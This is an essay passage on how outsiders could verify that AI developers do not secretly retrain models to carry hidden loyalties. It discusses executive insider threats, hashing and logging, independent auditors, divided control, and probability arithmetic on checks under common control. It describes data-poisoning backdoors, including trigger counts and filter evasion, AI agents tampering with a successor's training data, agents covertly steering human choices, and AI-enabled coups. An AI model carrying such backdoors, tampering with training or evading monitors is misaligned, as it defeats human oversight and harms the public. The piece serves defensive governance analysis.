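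Grok's deference to Musk was also unusually easy to detect, because ordinary questions triggered it and users could see the evidence on the screen. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained revealed their loyalty only to a particular kind of user, and black-box audits mostly missed it.

### Limits on the people in charge

Security departments mostly worry about outsiders and junior staff. Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives need particular scrutiny, because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars' software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly only during them.

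To prevent one model from being swapped for another, Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers regularly check the model they are serving against a reference hash. Several people would have to approve each deployment, and a log would show who they were and what testing they relied on. Ideally, the developer would also record the whole training run, including the weights, data and random seed at every step. Banerjee and Aarne concede that storage would be a serious obstacle. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes two terabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone.

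*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. It addresses the risk from people at the top more directly, recommending security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work, and more than one person would review every piece of code. The developer would fingerprint each model straight after training and keep the fingerprint in several safe places. The position paper calls for "zero-trust governance" of the training process, with executives included. Under zero trust, the system checks each request for access afresh, regardless of the person's rank or whether they are already inside the building.

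A chief executive might have no access to the training data and might need approval from two people in different departments to change the deployed model. These controls would stop an executive who wanted to act alone and unseen, but would do less against one prepared to spend a year reorganizing the company. Both approvers work for the executive, who could replace them or merge their departments under a loyal deputy.

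At least one approval should come from somebody the executive can't dismiss. Forethought suggests contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects or deployments. That could work when the company is the only suspect. If the company and the government may have made a private deal, someone else must hold the veto, such as a court or a legislative committee with members from rival parties.

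An approver also has to understand the request. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which AI agents advised people. The experimenters had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Requiring two signatures offers little protection if both signatories read the same AI-written summary.

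Banerjee and Aarne's security standard would have three levels, graded by the attacker's resources. The lowest is meant to withstand disgruntled employees and about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The middle level is for attacks by about 100 people with $10 million, and the highest is for attacks by 1,000 people with nearly $1 billion. A chief executive doesn't fit on this scale, because it measures what an attacker must spend to gain access that a chief executive already has.

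These limits also have drawbacks that might lead a company to drop them. Researchers fine-tune models all the time, as Forethought notes, and any fine-tuning run could produce a model that ignores the published text. Requiring two signatures for each run would slow research badly. Splitting up knowledge of the data filters makes it harder for one insider to evade them all, but it leaves more power with the few people who understand the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne admit this, and think developers will adopt such measures only if they become less of a nuisance.

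### Checkers from outside the company

Limits on access make a secret change harder to make. To detect one, an outsider needs tools that the developer did not supply. The position paper recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems being evaluated. It warns that an attacker able to corrupt a model's training could also corrupt the model's monitor.

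Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government staff could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to check each other's work. This would reduce the risk that all the models fail in the same way, but wouldn't remove it, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Human reviewers, the obvious alternative to AI checkers, see very little of what happens inside these companies. Pistillo and colleagues calculated the proportions from the companies' own figures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. That is roughly one transcript in every one to two million, and the estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures suggest that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions went to further review. If an AI agent tampered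 with a successor's training data, the company would almost certainly have to rely on another AI to detect it.

An auditor can at least measure how well this arrangement works. Airport security officials in the United States project images of imaginary weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and count how many the screeners spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI agents' work. Testers would plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and count how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

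Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known poison in training data for the same purpose, and they calculate how good a data filter would have to be. In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, were enough to install a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If the same amount would work on a much larger model and the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, so a determined attacker could still manage it against an excellent filter.

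An auditor could also search for the trigger in the training data. Banerjee suggests that if the developer can prove that nobody has altered the data since training, an auditor could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. A trigger that the model learned from the data should appear somewhere in it. The search would take a great deal of computing and would miss inductive backdoors, where the model learns the trigger by generalising from harmless examples and the trigger never appears in the data.

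### The arithmetic of independence

Planting flaws is a way to measure how often a check misses something, but not how likely it is that one party controls every check, because such a party could let its checkers catch the planted flaws and ignore the real one.

Suppose a developer has broken its promise and *n* checks might reveal it. With probability *c*, one party controls all the checks, and they all miss. Otherwise each check misses with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that nothing comes to light is

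`c + (1 − c) × qⁿ`

The table uses *q* = 0.1, so each honest check catches the cheat nine times out of ten.

| Number of checks | No common control (c = 0) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With *c* at 0.05, three checks miss about 5.1% of the time, and adding more checks cannot bring that below 5%. Two checks with *c* at 0.01 miss less often than a thousand with *c* at 0.05. If a developer's audits all depend on records from the same office, each new audit soon adds almost nothing.

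Separate ownership helps much more. Suppose six checks are split into two groups of three. Each group has a 5% chance of being under common control, and control of one group doesn't make control of the other more likely. Each group misses about 5.1% of the time, so both miss about 0.26% of the time. If there were instead a 5% chance that one owner controlled all six checks, they would all miss about 5% of the time.

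The value *c* is the chance of common control *given that the party is cheating*. It depends on the party as well as the checks, and nobody can look it up. Most developers could not corrupt every checker, but one planning a large deception would want to start with the checkers and would probably not go ahead until it controlled them. The formula also makes a favorable assumption about the honest checks, which is that their mistakes are unrelated.

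*c* may be close to zero for a small company selling to cautious customers, but it could be large for a developer that has the world's most capable AI, allies in government, and AI systems doing most of its internal work. People who take that possibility seriously respond to it in at least four different ways.

### Making deceit expensive

Security engineers tend to answer that checks such as hashes, logs and divided duties can be valuable without being unbeatable. Every link that an outsider watches forces a cheat to falsify something more, and usually to involve another person, who may make a mistake or talk. If each participant has a 5% chance of talking in any year, the chance of a scheme staying secret for five years is about 46% with three participants and 0.6% with twenty.

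This argument is good as long as a developer needs people. Forethought describes a chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect to remove the last humans from AI research and development between 2027 and 2028. Their sources for those dates are an OpenAI publication and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so these are insiders' forecasts and could easily be wrong. Even so, deceit will become easier as automation spreads, unless the AI systems themselves refuse to take part.

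Forethought wants developers to train AI systems that do research to refuse to insert a secret loyalty, and to train others to alert independent outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup. This would bring back the risk that a participant reveals the plot. But the developer does the training, so the protection has to be in place and verified before its leaders want to remove it.

Checking is also difficult because honest developers have to keep some changes confidential. A company that discovers a prompt for extracting bioweapons advice from its model should fix the model before disclosing the problem, and a detailed account of the fix might help people get around it. Outsiders who treat every unexplained change as a betrayal will keep accusing honest companies, but if they accept "security reasons" without question, they are no longer checking the promise.

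Developers usually compromise by showing the confidential part to a few outsiders. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that the public version leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with the same kind of assurance about redactions as the report on the Hugging Face breach. Forethought wants auditors to have enough access to judge whether redactions are justified, and wants information that can't be public to go to several trusted groups, including employees, officials and legislators from all major parties.

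The compromise can provide weak assurance. Pistillo and colleagues describe a later METR assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and call it the most extensive independent assessment so far. Readers of the published version could not see most of the decisive evidence. The assessors had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but that check was dropped midway.

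Reviewers can find some failings without access to secret information. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk.

Hashes could let a developer keep the details of a change confidential without hiding that it made one. On the day it changed its model, the developer could write a note explaining why, publish the note's hash, and promise to release the note after, say, a year. It couldn't rewrite the note in the meantime without being detected, because the new version wouldn't match the hash. If outsiders also received attested hashes of the deployed weights and instructions, they would know whenever either had changed. They could then tell, without learning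 what the change was, that a change with no corresponding note hash broke the promise not to alter the model secretly. The developer could still write a false note, but it would have to commit to the lie when it published the hash.

### Trusting the people in charge

Thompson advised trusting people more than code, and this advice has more merit than security engineers usually allow. Somebody has to choose the auditors, hold the keys and decide what the published text will say. A leader of good character will set up checks that a worse successor would have blocked. Forethought adds, more optimistically, that leaders who don't yet know who will end up with the power have good reason to support limits on everyone, including themselves. Some leaders may consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appears.

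But people judge a leader's character before the leader has the power in question. Banerjee and Aarne expect that a sudden jump in capabilities could expose executives to unprecedented temptation or pressure, and nobody's record shows how they would respond. The leader may also be gone by then. A board can replace a chief executive quickly, and the new one gets the same access to the company's systems.

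One fairly good test of character is whether a leader gives up power while it is still easy to keep. Giving an outsider a veto that the company can't later cancel is hard to fake, whereas an executive who only says that such power would be safe with them has shown nothing. But the test works by limiting the executive's power, so it is partly an argument for dividing control.

### Dividing control early

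Of the four answers, only this one acts directly on *c*. If separate bodies control the training data, the audits and the deployed weights, and none can dismiss the others, no single party can quietly take over every check. Forethought favors strong independent boards, staff who keep their influence even once AI could replace them, and contracts that neither the company nor the government can change alone. It also prefers several leading developers to one, partly because their models can monitor each other in high-stakes settings.

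The timing of an agreement to divide control matters more than its details. The people who hold control have to agree to share it, and they will probably become less willing as it becomes more valuable. A company with five close rivals loses little by accepting an outside veto on secret retraining, but a company two years ahead of everyone would give up a great deal, and there may be no one left who could make it accept. Davidson's research note for Forethought places the danger point at AI that matches human experts in AI research. That is a reasonable deadline for dividing control, though an uncomfortable one, because nobody is likely to announce the date in advance.

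Dividing AI development among more developers increases racing and gives thieves more places to try to steal the model weights. Forethought accepts that one central project could ease the race, invest more in safety and guard its secrets better, and it describes the choice as a difficult balance. Sharing military or hacking capabilities widely could also arm terrorists, so Forethought would limit those capabilities to a few trusted bodies that watch each other.

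Division can also be a formality. People in three bodies with separate budgets may still owe their jobs to one president, in which case the division hardly changes *c*.

### Are late checks worth anything?

The most pessimistic view is that a sufficiently powerful party is not worth checking. Forethought comes close to this view when it considers a single project far ahead of all others. That project would know much more than anyone else about creating and detecting secret loyalties, so outsiders could hardly audit it. Its own audits would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems conducting them might have the same secret loyalty.

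The arithmetic supports this in the extreme case. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer has broken its promise. Suppose also that honest developers always pass, and that this developer has passed all three checks with *q* = 0.1.

| Chance that a cheat controls every check (c) | Chance of a broken promise after three clean results |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
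| 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the outsider learns nothing, because a cheating developer would pass the check as easily as an honest one. A late check may even do harm, because a public that doesn't know the value of *c* may trust a last-row check as much as a first-row one.

Still, the conclusion holds only if *c* is very close to one, and few rulers or companies have ever had that much control. Even a party that has it may not know that it does, and fear of having overlooked one checker could restrain it. A failed check is informative however powerful the party is, because a party that controlled every check would not have let one fail.

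Evidence that a developer gave to outsiders early keeps its value. If a university abroad received the hashes of a model's weights in 2026, along with sealed notes on every change since, an executive who gained control of every auditor in 2029 could stop sending new records but could not alter those the university already held. Forethought similarly concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures it proposes, but argues that government oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces would remain, because nobody can remove those alone.
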